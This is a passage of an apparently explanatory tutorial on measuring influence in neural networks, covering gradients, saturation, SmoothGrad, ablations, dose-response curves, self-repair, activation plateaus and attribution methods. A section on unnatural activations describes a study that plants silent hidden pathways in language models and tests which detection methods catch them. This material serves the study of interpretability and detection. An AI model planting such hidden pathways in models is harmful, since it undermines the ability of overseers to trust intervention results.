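| C and x1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

For V, the positive and negative slopes cancel in the signed average, but the mean absolute gradient of 1 shows that V responds at full strength to x1 on every input. The signed average is therefore an unreliable test of whether a source matters at all. It is still useful alongside the unsigned average, which can't show which way the target will move when the source rises on every input. Both averages come from the same gradients, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation.

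The same cancellation can occur in language models. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words using the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer, averaged over many prompts and word positions. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) study which directions produce responses that don't cancel when averaged. For a perturbation in a given direction, they divide the length of the average response by the average length of the responses. This ratio, which they call coherence, is 1 if the responses all point the same way and 0 if they cancel. T has a coherence of 1 with respect to x1, and V has a coherence of 0.

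The strength of a direction in the averaged Jacobian equals its average response multiplied by its coherence. A feature with large effects that depend on context can therefore rank below a weaker feature whose effect never varies. Ostrow and colleagues suggest a prompt that declares "today is opposite day" as an example of such a context. They also warn that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged, and show visible differences in four open language models. V is an extreme case because its gradient never equals its average gradient of 0. Ostrow and colleagues reject an earlier explanation of the lens based on Stein's lemma, because activations in language models are far from Gaussian.

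An unsigned average can still hide variation, because a moderate response to every input and a large response to a few can have the same mean. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, also report the spread. For each unit of an image classifier, they compute the length of its gradient with respect to the whole image, then divide the standard deviation of this length across images by its mean. This ratio is 0 for V and 2.3 for T, which responds to only 16 per cent of inputs. In their experiments, the gradients varied more in networks trained to have units specialised for one class. Such units may resemble T, responding strongly to a few images and not at all to most.

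Raw gradients also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.5 for each year of age and by 0.001 for each dollar of income. Age has the larger gradient, but recording income in thousands of dollars raises the gradient for income to 1 and reverses the ranking.

Multiplying each gradient by the standard deviation of its input removes the dependence on units. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and $20,000 for income, the scaled gradients are 6 and 20, whatever units are used. Each scaled gradient estimates how much the output changes when its input changes by one standard deviation, so it depends on the data as well as the network and can differ between populations.

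The standard deviation is a poor guide to typical variation when a feature is mostly zero. A feature that equals 2 on a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.6, but it changes by 2 whenever it turns on. Multiplying the gradient by 2 therefore reflects the feature's actual changes better than multiplying it by 0.6.

### Growth and decay with depth

Small changes in a perturbation's size at each layer can compound. If each of 50 layers stretched the perturbation by 10 per cent, it would end up 117 times as large; if each shrank it by 10 per cent, about half a per cent of it would remain.

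The largest singular value of a layer's Jacobian is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small change in its input. Multiplying these values across layers gives only an upper limit for the whole network, because the change that one layer stretches most may not come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles changes in its first coordinate and halves changes in its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest stretch of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every change the same size.

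Raghu and colleagues found that in networks with random weights, a perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers that remain after it, if the weights are large enough. In a trained image classifier, adding noise to the first layer's weights cut accuracy by 0.7, while adding the same amount to the fifth layer's weights cut it by 0.02. In another classifier, the weights grew enough during training to bring the network into the range of exponential growth. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its mean and variance over a batch of examples, reduced the growth of perturbations.

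Language models have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. If the block computes F(x), the result is x + F(x), and its Jacobian is I + J_F, where I is the identity matrix and J_F is the Jacobian of F. The identity term carries a perturbation of x forward even when F does not respond to it.

They also normalise activations before each block. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector x by its root-mean-square size S. Jaca and colleagues give its Jacobian as

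J = (1/S)(I - xxᵀ/|x|²),

leaving out the learned weights that usually follow. Doubling x halves the response to a given perturbation. A perturbation along x itself has no effect, because normalising (3.3, 4.4) gives the same result as normalising (3, 4). The block therefore does not respond to that part of the change, but the residual connection still passes it on.

Jaca and colleagues measured how these parts combine in a trained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In every layer, both the attention block and the feed-forward block, which processes each word separately, stretched some perturbations. But a small perturbation to one word's activations grew only in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank near the end, so exponential growth in the remaining depth describes this model poorly. They found the same pattern in a model with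 3.8 billion parameters.

In the middle layers, the size of the response was almost exactly proportional to the size of the perturbation, as the gradient predicts for small changes (the fitted power was 0.993, where 1 means proportional). With very small perturbations, the response stopped shrinking once it reached the rounding error of the 16-bit arithmetic. When checking a gradient by making a small change and running the network again, it therefore helps to try several sizes to avoid measuring rounding error.

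*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) tracks how much the layers of two small language models stretch a small perturbation over the course of training. Because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, the paper divides each layer's largest stretch by the growth in the length of the activations. In the 70-million-parameter model, the geometric mean of this relative stretch over the six layers rose from about 2 to about 10. The largest stretch across the whole stack, which was not corrected for activation growth, increased much less than the layers' separate stretches would suggest, because the directions they stretched most became less aligned. It still reached several hundred times the original perturbation. These measurements come from small models and only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

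Results on alignment are similar in larger models. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the leading input directions of the next about as little as random directions would. The paper then multiplied the Jacobians together and measured the effective rank of the product. For Llama, this rank is 4,096 if the product stretches all 4,096 directions equally and 1 if it stretches only one.

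The effective rank was 6.7 for the whole of Llama. In OLMo 3 7B it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training must account for much of the concentration. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the total, but the others may still have small effects. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore go too far in concluding that only about seven directions in Llama survive from input to output.

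Because of this concentration, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only a small component along the few directions that the network stretches most. The response to random noise may therefore greatly understate the response to a feature that lies along one of those few. The largest singular value overstates the response to almost every other feature. Computing the gradient along the feature's own direction avoids both errors.

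### Saturation

At x1 = 0, the unit T = ReLU(x1 - 1) is saturated, meaning its output is flat around that input. Its gradient with respect to x1 is therefore 0, even though raising x1 to 2 would raise T from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x2 is also 0, in this case because no path connects x2 to T. Gradients at this input alone can't distinguish an inactive path from a missing one.

The gradients are even more misleading at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0.5, where C is saturated. Both gradients are zero, even though the inputs have raised C to its maximum of 1 and setting them both to zero would lower it to 0.

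Probabilities saturate too. With two possible next words, the gradient of one word's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 - p). This gradient is 0.25 when the two logits are equal and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, tried to predict the test loss of trained image classifiers from how strongly the outputs responded to the input. The size of the Jacobian had a correlation of 0.41 with test loss when they computed it from the logits, but only 0.12 when they computed it from the probabilities. The variance of the logits after adding random noise to the images had a higher correlation, 0.65, and took less than a tenth of the time to compute. These results support measuring in logits, but only indirectly, because test loss is not a measure of influence.

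Saturation shows up as an effect that appears only when the change passes a certain size. For T at x1 = 0, raising x1 by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 has no effect, but raising it by 1.5 changes T by 0.5. Averaging gradients over the data also helps, because x1 is above the threshold on some inputs. Averaging them along a path from a baseline helps too.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient can also be a poor measure of influence when it changes too much between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built ReLU networks with random weights, 200 units per layer and a single number as input, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. The gradient changed gradually from point to point with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

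They explain this by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over the paths whose units are all on. They assume that each input switches on half the units in each layer, and that both inputs switch on a given unit a quarter of the time, as they would if an independent coin flip decided whether each input switched it on. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so each layer halves the share of paths the two inputs have in common. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2^L for L layers. After 10 layers it is about 0.001, although the typical size of the gradient has not changed.

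Residual connections slow this decay by providing paths that no unit can switch off. Without normalisation, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L, where L is the number of layers, and reaches 0.06 after 10 layers. With batch normalisation, it falls roughly as 1/√L, and scaling down each block's output before adding it slows the decay further. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 without this scaling and 0.7 with each output multiplied by 0.1.

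These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The results also assume two typical inputs, whereas inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients however deep the network is. The formulas therefore don't predict how reliable a gradient is in a trained language model. A direct check is to add a little noise to the input and recompute the gradient. If the output hardly changes but the gradients point in different directions, the gradient at a single input poorly describes the network's behavior around that input.

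*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained weather model in which noise changed the rain forecast for the Paris area by about 1 per cent but moved the areas with the largest gradients to other places on the map.

### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients computed at many noisy copies of an input. With Gaussian noise δ of standard deviation σ, it estimates E[grad f(x + δ)]. Torop and colleagues explain that this expectation is exactly the gradient of a smoothed function, E[f(x + δ)], which averages f over noisy copies of x. This equality holds for ReLU networks.

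For T, the gradient of the smoothed function is Φ((x1 - 1)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. This gradient equals the probability that x1 plus the noise is above the threshold of 1. For V, the smoothed gradient is 2Φ(x1/σ) - 1.

| Noise width σ | T at x1 = 0 | V at x1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
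| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

As the noise widens, the smoothed gradient shows the dependence of T on x1 that saturation had hidden. But V looks less responsive, because more samples fall on the other side of zero, where the slope has the opposite sign. No width is right for both, since σ sets the size of the neighbourhood the gradient describes. Sarpong and Commey count the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that define an attribution, so any report of a SmoothGrad result should include σ.

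Essafouri and colleagues treat gradients as spurious when they pass through units that only the noise switches on. These gradients are spurious if we want to know how the network behaves very close to the input. But for T at x1 = 0, they are the only evidence that x1 matters.

A small noise width can describe a large neighbourhood when the input has many dimensions. Independent noise of width σ in each of d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, σ = 0.1 moves the input by about 5.5. Describing a neighbourhood of radius r therefore requires σ near r/√d. Independent noise also lacks the correlations found in the data, so it can produce inputs unlike any the network was trained on.

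With too few samples, the estimated gradient can still be exactly zero. When σ = 0.5, only about 2 per cent of draws push x1 from 0 past the threshold of T, so there is roughly a one in three chance that none of 50 draws will. Repeating the calculation with new noise shows whether the estimate is stable.

Averaging has another drawback when noise shifts the gradient's peaks. If one noisy map peaks at position 3 and another at position 5, their average has two half-sized peaks. Essafouri and colleagues propose WassersteinGrad, which averages the positions instead and gives a single peak at 4. It scored better than standard gradient methods in their own weather tests. However, the gradient at position 4 may have been zero in both maps, and the method discards signs before averaging. The result summarises where the network tends to be sensitive, but its values are no longer rates at which the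 output responds to any input.

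## Measuring the response to a real change by intervening

To intervene, the experimenter makes a change and measures its finite effect, including the effect of any units that switch on or off along the way, whereas a gradient predicts the response without making the change. Each measurement takes an extra forward pass, and the result depends on several choices that the experimenter has to make and report.

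### Running an intervention

To measure how much a language model's prediction depends on one feature, we first run the model on a prompt and record the feature's activation and the target, for example the difference in logit between two possible next words. We then choose a replacement value and the positions where it applies, since the model computes separate activations for each word in the prompt. We run the prompt again, overwrite the activation at those positions and recompute everything downstream. The finite effect is the new value of the target minus the old one. We repeat this over many prompts and several replacement values.

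Replacing an activation with its own stored value should leave the network's output unchanged, apart from rounding error. If the output changes by more than that, the code is probably overwriting the wrong activation or the wrong position.

The measured effect also depends on which later activations we recompute. For example, if V = |x1| and we change x1 from 1.5 to -1.5, the first hidden unit switches off, the second switches on, and V stays at 1.5, so the total effect is zero. If we instead hold the second hidden unit at its original value of 0, V falls from 1.5 to 0, which is the effect along the path through the first unit alone. Researchers call this freezing a component, and they use it to find out which components carry an effect.

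### Choosing the replacement value

At x1 = 1.5, the threshold feature T = ReLU(x1 - 1) equals 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The first-order estimate of the effect of setting x1 to zero is therefore -1.5, three times the actual change of -0.5.

| Intervention on x1 | New value of x1 | Change in T | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | -0.5 | What changes if this activation is off? |
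| Mean ablation | 0, the mean of x1 | -0.5 | What changes if later layers always receive the average value? |
| Resample ablation | A random draw from the data | -0.417 on average | What changes, on average, if the value comes from an unrelated input? |
| Patching from an input with x1 = 2 | 2 | +0.5 | How much of the difference between two inputs passes through here? |
| Steering by +1 | 2.5 | +1 | What does a push of this size do? |

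The figure for resampling is the average of T over the data, 0.083, minus the starting value of 0.5. A single draw is unlikely to give this figure, because about 84 per cent of draws fall below the threshold and change T by -0.5, and about 7 per cent exceed 1.5 and raise T. Reporting the spread as well as the average shows this variation.

Zero and mean ablation agree here only because x1 has a mean of zero. They would differ if we ablated V, which averages 0.80 and is never negative. If a later layer takes V as input, setting V to zero gives that layer the lowest value V can take, which corresponds to x1 being exactly 0, so zero ablation isn't a neutral way to remove information. Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If a feature is 1 on half the inputs and -1 on the rest, its mean is 0, which no input produces.

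The choice matters in practice in language models, where every block reads from and adds to a shared running sum called the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive option, because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later components that do matter. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve performance. Mean ablation preserves whatever the component writes on every input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each word position over 20,000 samples, which also preserves what a component always writes at a given position.

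### Response against size

A single ablation gives one point on the response curve. The table gives more points for T, starting from x1 = 1.5, and for C = min(1, x1 + x2), starting from x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.

| Amount subtracted | Change in T | Change in C, from x1 only | Change in C, from both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | -0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 0 | -1 |
| 1.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -2 |

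T responds one for one until x1 reaches the threshold, then stops. C doesn't respond at first, then responds at full strength. An experimenter who tried only one size of change could rank either feature above the other, depending on the size. In medicine, curves like these are called dose-response curves. The comparison is useful because the usual ablations apply changes of different sizes to different inputs.

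Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise. They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed only in the fact asserted. If an activation is a on one statement and a' on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing it with v gives a dose of

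λ = (v - m) / ((a - a')/2).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 puts it midway between the two statements, and -1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of -2, which overshoots the partner's dose of -1. For another pair with activations of 2.1 and 1.9, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of -20. Mean ablation with a dataset mean of 2.2 gives doses of 0.2 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so "removing" the signal doubles it in the second pair. We calculate the dose by dividing by the difference between the pair's activations, so pairs with the smallest differences get the most extreme doses.

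The remedy is to choose and vary the dose. Doses between -1 and 1 keep the intervention between two values that the model produced on real statements, which makes the results easier to compare across prompts.

### Redundancy and self-repair

C is saturated at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so setting only one input to zero leaves C unchanged, but setting both to zero lowers it by 1. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

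Running the test in the opposite direction gives a different answer. Starting from (0, 0), where C is 0, restoring x1 alone raises C by 1, and so does restoring x2 alone. Each input is therefore sufficient to bring C to 1, though neither is necessary. Because the two directions can give different answers, researchers patch both ways, copying activations from an altered prompt into the original and vice versa.

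Language models contain similar redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, that copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the model's preference for the right name, measured as its logit minus the wrong name's, only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight other heads, known as backups, to that difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

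Researchers call this self-repair. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They also ablated the main heads while freezing the backups at their original outputs, and this lowered the preference for the right name by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helps preserve the answer.

Finding a backup requires measuring its effect before and after removing the main components. In C, the effect of removing x2 grows from 0 to 1 once x1 is gone, while the effect of removing an irrelevant input stays at 0. Gradients and separate ablations can't distinguish x2 from an irrelevant input at (1, 1), because they give zero for both. Gong and colleagues prove that the same can happen in general.

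They ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small by how much their ablation effects grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads that caused similar damage, the 94 per cent figure fell to 40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much damage this does. The method needs a known set of main components to start from, and its scores were a weaker guide elsewhere. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, their rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12.

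Self-repair can have several causes. One is slack, as in C, where no unit reacts to the loss of x1 because x2 was already enough. Normalisation can also cause it, because removing a component can shorten the residual stream's vector, and dividing by the smaller length amplifies what remains. Gong and colleagues tested this by holding the normalisation factors at their original values, and the backups' effects still grew about 80 per cent as much as they had without this control. Normalisation therefore explains little of the repair they found.

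A third cause is a component that was already opposing the main one before the intervention. Suppose one unit adds s to the output, and a later unit reads s and adds -0.4s. With s = 1, the output is 0.6. Removing the first unit lowers the output by only 0.6, although its direct contribution was 1. The later unit follows the same rule before and after the removal, but its contribution rises from -0.4 to 0, which looks like compensation.

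A single ablation can't separate a unit of this kind from one that switches on only after damage. A dose-response curve can, because the first gives a straight line and the second stays flat until some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of their four models that carried just over half the effect on the true-or-false answer, then varied the dose on those neurons. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the answer and fitted

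contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope, which they call a counterweight, opposes the main neurons' signal.

Of 81 later components that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and -1 explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance in the contributions at 0.5 and -0.5, depending on the model. Beyond a dose of -1, the response levelled off.

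The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation. In the four large models, they studied one task, read the answer at one word and chose candidate components for their links to words about truth and falsity. In the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes, and three did not. The straight lines are still good evidence that much of what looks like an emergency response is an ordinary one.

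Ordinary opposition between components also seems common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open language models, the vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2, where 0 means unrelated and -1 means exactly opposite. To test whether one layer was responding to the other, they multiplied a layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing output's direction, most strongly in the early layers.

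Cosine similarity gives the direction of the response but not its size, so Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to measure the size. The next layer cancelled almost all of a small change along many of the directions that made up most of the first layer's output, and amplified the change by about half along others. An effect measured one layer after an intervention may therefore be much larger than the effect that reaches the output. They found no such cancellation in GPT-2, so this mechanism can't explain the backup heads there.

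### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can put the network in a state that no input would produce. The measured effect is then real, but we may learn little from it about how the network works on ordinary inputs.

This happens easily when an experimenter replaces some coordinates and leaves others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves it for activations that lie within a fixed distance of a centre. If that distance is 1 and the centre is (0, 0), the activations (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both possible, but replacing the second coordinate of (0.9, 0) with that of (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre. Enough swaps of this kind are certain to produce some activations beyond the fixed distance.

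The same problem arises when inputs are correlated. If x1 and x2 are both 1.5 and we change x1 to -1.5, they differ by 3. With a correlation of 0.8, a gap that large occurs in about two examples in a million.

A network's response to such a state can hide a real dependence. For example, a feature might equal T + 2·ReLU(x2 - x1 - 2), where the second term is zero on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, so the feature almost always equals T. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 2.5, the feature equals 1. Setting x1 to zero lowers T to 0 but raises the second term from 0 to 1, so the feature still equals 1. The measured effect of x1 is therefore zero, although x1 alone determines the feature on almost every input.

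Hidden pathways can also make an intervention succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added such pathways to four language models and made sure they were silent on every test prompt. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" and to make a verb agree with its subject. Because Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

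On the pronoun task, the distance from the replaced activation to the nearest natural one did worse than chance in every model at detecting interventions that worked through a hidden pathway, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than interventions that worked properly. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needed a large one.

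Testing the downstream neurons worked better. The test limits each one to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It reliably detected pathways that drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the larger models, it did poorly when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

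In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions, and none of the simple patches that replaced the whole activation vector. This is only partly reassuring about ordinary patching, because in the planted models the test caught almost none of the pathways that used unusual combinations.

Using optimisation to find an intervention is riskier. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that swapping the component along it between two prompts changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when hidden pathways that drove neurons outside their usual ranges were available, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activity during the search cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on larger models.

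Researchers have three main replies to the objection, and each one changes what the intervention measures.

Resampling uses only values that the network has produced, but a value that is natural by itself can be unnatural in combination with the unchanged activations. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, replacing x1 with a random value from the data lowers C by 0.40 on average, because half the draws are negative. Drawing only from inputs where x2 is also 1 lowers C by just 0.03. The first figure measures the effect of varying x1 independently of x2, while the second measures the effect of the variation in x1 that occurs in the data when x2 is 1. Replacing both inputs with values from one other example also keeps the combination natural, but it doesn't separate the effect of x1 from that of x2.

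Another reply is to use optimal ablation, which replaces a value with the constant that best preserves the network's performance. For T, the constant value of x1 that keeps the output closest to its usual values, judged by squared error, is 1.083. This holds T at its average of 0.083, whereas the mean of x1 holds T at 0, and it lowers the average squared error from 0.075 to 0.068. Any remaining loss of performance can't be due to a poor choice of constant, so optimal ablation is a good way to test whether the network needs the information. It doesn't show what would happen under a change that occurs naturally.

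Small steps keep the activation near its original value and are less likely to switch on an unused pathway, but they miss effects that appear only past a threshold, as the gradient does for T at x1 = 0. Measuring the response at increasing step sizes is more informative, because a sudden change in the response shows where the behaviour changes and at which step size to look for unusual downstream activity.

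### Activation plateaus and the choice of control

In 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 seemed to offer a way to recognise real features from such curves. Its history shows how much an intervention's result can depend on the control.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, started from the theory that a network in superposition should have some way of suppressing small disturbances, because its overlapping features interfere with one another. They took an activation vector from an early layer, moved it gradually in a chosen direction and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

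The predictions barely changed at first as the vector moved away from an activation that the model had produced, and then they changed quickly. The flat start of this curve is called an activation plateau. In one set of curves, the plateau lasted until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. The predictions began to change immediately when the vector started at an artificial activation, drawn at random with the mean and covariance of real ones.

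The second finding was that moving towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving towards a random one. The difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features, so this looked like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 perturbations of each kind in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The steepest change came at a perturbation length of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random ones.

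But a direction towards a target is the target minus the original activation. After covering a fraction t of the distance from x to a target y, the activation is

x + t(y - x) = (1 - t)x + ty.

Moving an activation x toward another activation y adds part of y but also shrinks x. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified this as a flaw. They replaced y - x with the difference between two other activations, y1 - y2, which adds to x without shrinking it. They then repeated the comparison on about two million tokens in a middle layer of GPT-2 small.

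Directions that subtracted the original activation had larger effects than those that didn't, whether the targets were real or random. Without the subtraction, real and random directions had almost the same effect. The 2024 comparison used the subtraction for both real and random targets, so its presence alone doesn't explain why real targets appeared to have larger effects, but that advantage depended on it. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in the result about directions. Giglemiani and colleagues used the same kind of direction, so their gap between 21 and 26 is open to the same doubt.

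Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to disturb GPT-2 far more than a random change of the same length, but that comparison used random changes spread equally over all directions. When the random changes instead had the covariance of real activations, the two disturbances were much closer in size, although how close varied by layer. Changes along SAE feature directions also had a larger effect than the evenly spread random changes, but whether they had a larger effect than the covariance-matched ones depended on the SAE.

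The plateaus themselves have held up better. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed an activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For unrelated prompts in two families of models, the output typically stayed near its starting value, jumped and then stayed near its final value. The jump became sharper with training and with model size, while in untrained models the output changed almost linearly. They mention Gemma as an exception. This design also subtracts the original activation, but deliberately, because it tests what happens between two real activations.

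For pairs of similar prompts, the curves were close to straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. But their curves show distance as a share of the final distance, so a nearly straight curve could result from either a large change or a tiny one. Plotting the absolute change as well would show which it was.

In 2025, experiments on GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the feed-forward (MLP) blocks. Freezing the attention blocks' outputs along the path between two prompts made little difference, but freezing the MLP blocks' outputs removed the plateaus. The MLP Jacobians were small on the plateaus and peaked at the jump, which connects the curves to the gradients at each point. The plateaus also became flatter as the change passed through more layers, which fits with weak responses compounding over layers. A version of the model without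 normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them.

Later work revived the idea that some directions are special by testing directions with a clearer meaning. A contrastive direction is the difference between two average activations, such as the average over thirty English prompts and the average over thirty matched Mandarin prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, the plateau ended after much smaller moves along contrastive directions than along differences between unrelated activations. The same held for directions between two programming languages and between male and female. SAE feature directions mostly behaved like random directions.

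These random controls have roughly the right covariance and don't subtract the original activation, so they avoid the 2024 problem. A milder version may remain, because moving an English prompt towards Mandarin subtracts the average English activation, part of which the prompt shares. Some of the response could therefore come from removing English rather than adding Mandarin. Moving the same prompt in the opposite direction, further towards English, would help separate the two effects. The experiments also cover only three contrasts, with ten held-out prompts for each, so they don't yet establish a general test for features.

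A small calculation shows why covariance matters for such controls. Suppose C is not saturated, so that it changes by the same amount as x1 + x2. Random perturbations with a root mean square length of 1, spread evenly over all directions, change C by a root mean square amount of 1. Perturbations of the same root mean square length but with the covariance of the data change it by 1.34, because x1 and x2 then tend to rise and fall together. A candidate direction that changed C by 1.3 would therefore seem to have an unusually large effect compared with the first control, but not compared with the second.

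We can build matched controls for a language model by subtracting one stored activation from another, both from unrelated prompts, and scaling the difference to the same length as the candidate perturbation. We then add this difference to the original activation, without moving towards any target. Plotting the candidate and the controls on the same axes, over a range of sizes in both directions, shows whether they differ in strength, in threshold or only at sizes far beyond normal variation. Some individual curves are worth plotting too, because averaging sudden jumps that occur at different sizes produces a smooth slope that none of the inputs has.

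## Dividing an output among its inputs

The effects of separate interventions may not add up to the output we want to explain. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the feature C = min(1, x1 + x2) equals 1, yet setting either input alone to zero changes nothing. To say how much each input contributed, we need a rule for dividing the output, which attribution methods supply. They compare the input x with a baseline x' and assign each input i a share φ_i of the difference between the outputs at x and x'.

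Most of them aim for completeness, which requires the shares to sum to that difference:

Σ_i φ_i = f(x) - f(x').

For C at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the shares must therefore sum to 1. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy completeness, but so do 1 and 0, or 7 and -6, which means a correct sum is no evidence that the division is sensible.

### Gradient times input

The simplest rule multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by the gradient at x:

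φ_i = (x_i - x'_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

With a baseline of zero, this is the gradient times the input, which gives the method its name. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass for all the inputs together.

For the threshold feature T = ReLU(x1 - 1) at x1 = 1.5, x1 gets a share of 1.5, although T is only 0.5 above its baseline value. The first-order estimate of the effect of setting x1 to zero has the same error. For C at (1, 1), both gradients are zero because C is saturated. Both inputs therefore get a share of zero, although the output rose by 1.

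Completeness fails in both cases, which we can detect with one more forward pass, at the baseline. But this check won't show which input has the wrong share.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at x with its average along a straight line from the baseline to x:

φ_i = (x_i - x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. At each point, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum, over inputs, of each input's gradient times the distance from its baseline value to its value in x. Integrating this rate over α gives the total change in output, so the method is complete.

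For T, the line runs from 0 to 1.5. The gradient is 0 over the first two thirds and 1 over the last third, so its average is 1/3 and x1 gets 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is the true difference. For C, the line passes through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each input gets 0.5.

In practice we compute the gradient at m evenly spaced points and average the results. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the true difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The paper recommends comparing the sum with the true difference and adding points if the two are not close enough. For T, ten points (excluding the baseline) give 0.6, twenty give 0.525 and a hundred give 0.51. The errors come from the kink at x1 = 1, which has points on both sides.

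### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players. We start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credit each input with the change in output when its turn comes. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_orders [v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)],

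where n is the number of inputs, S is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

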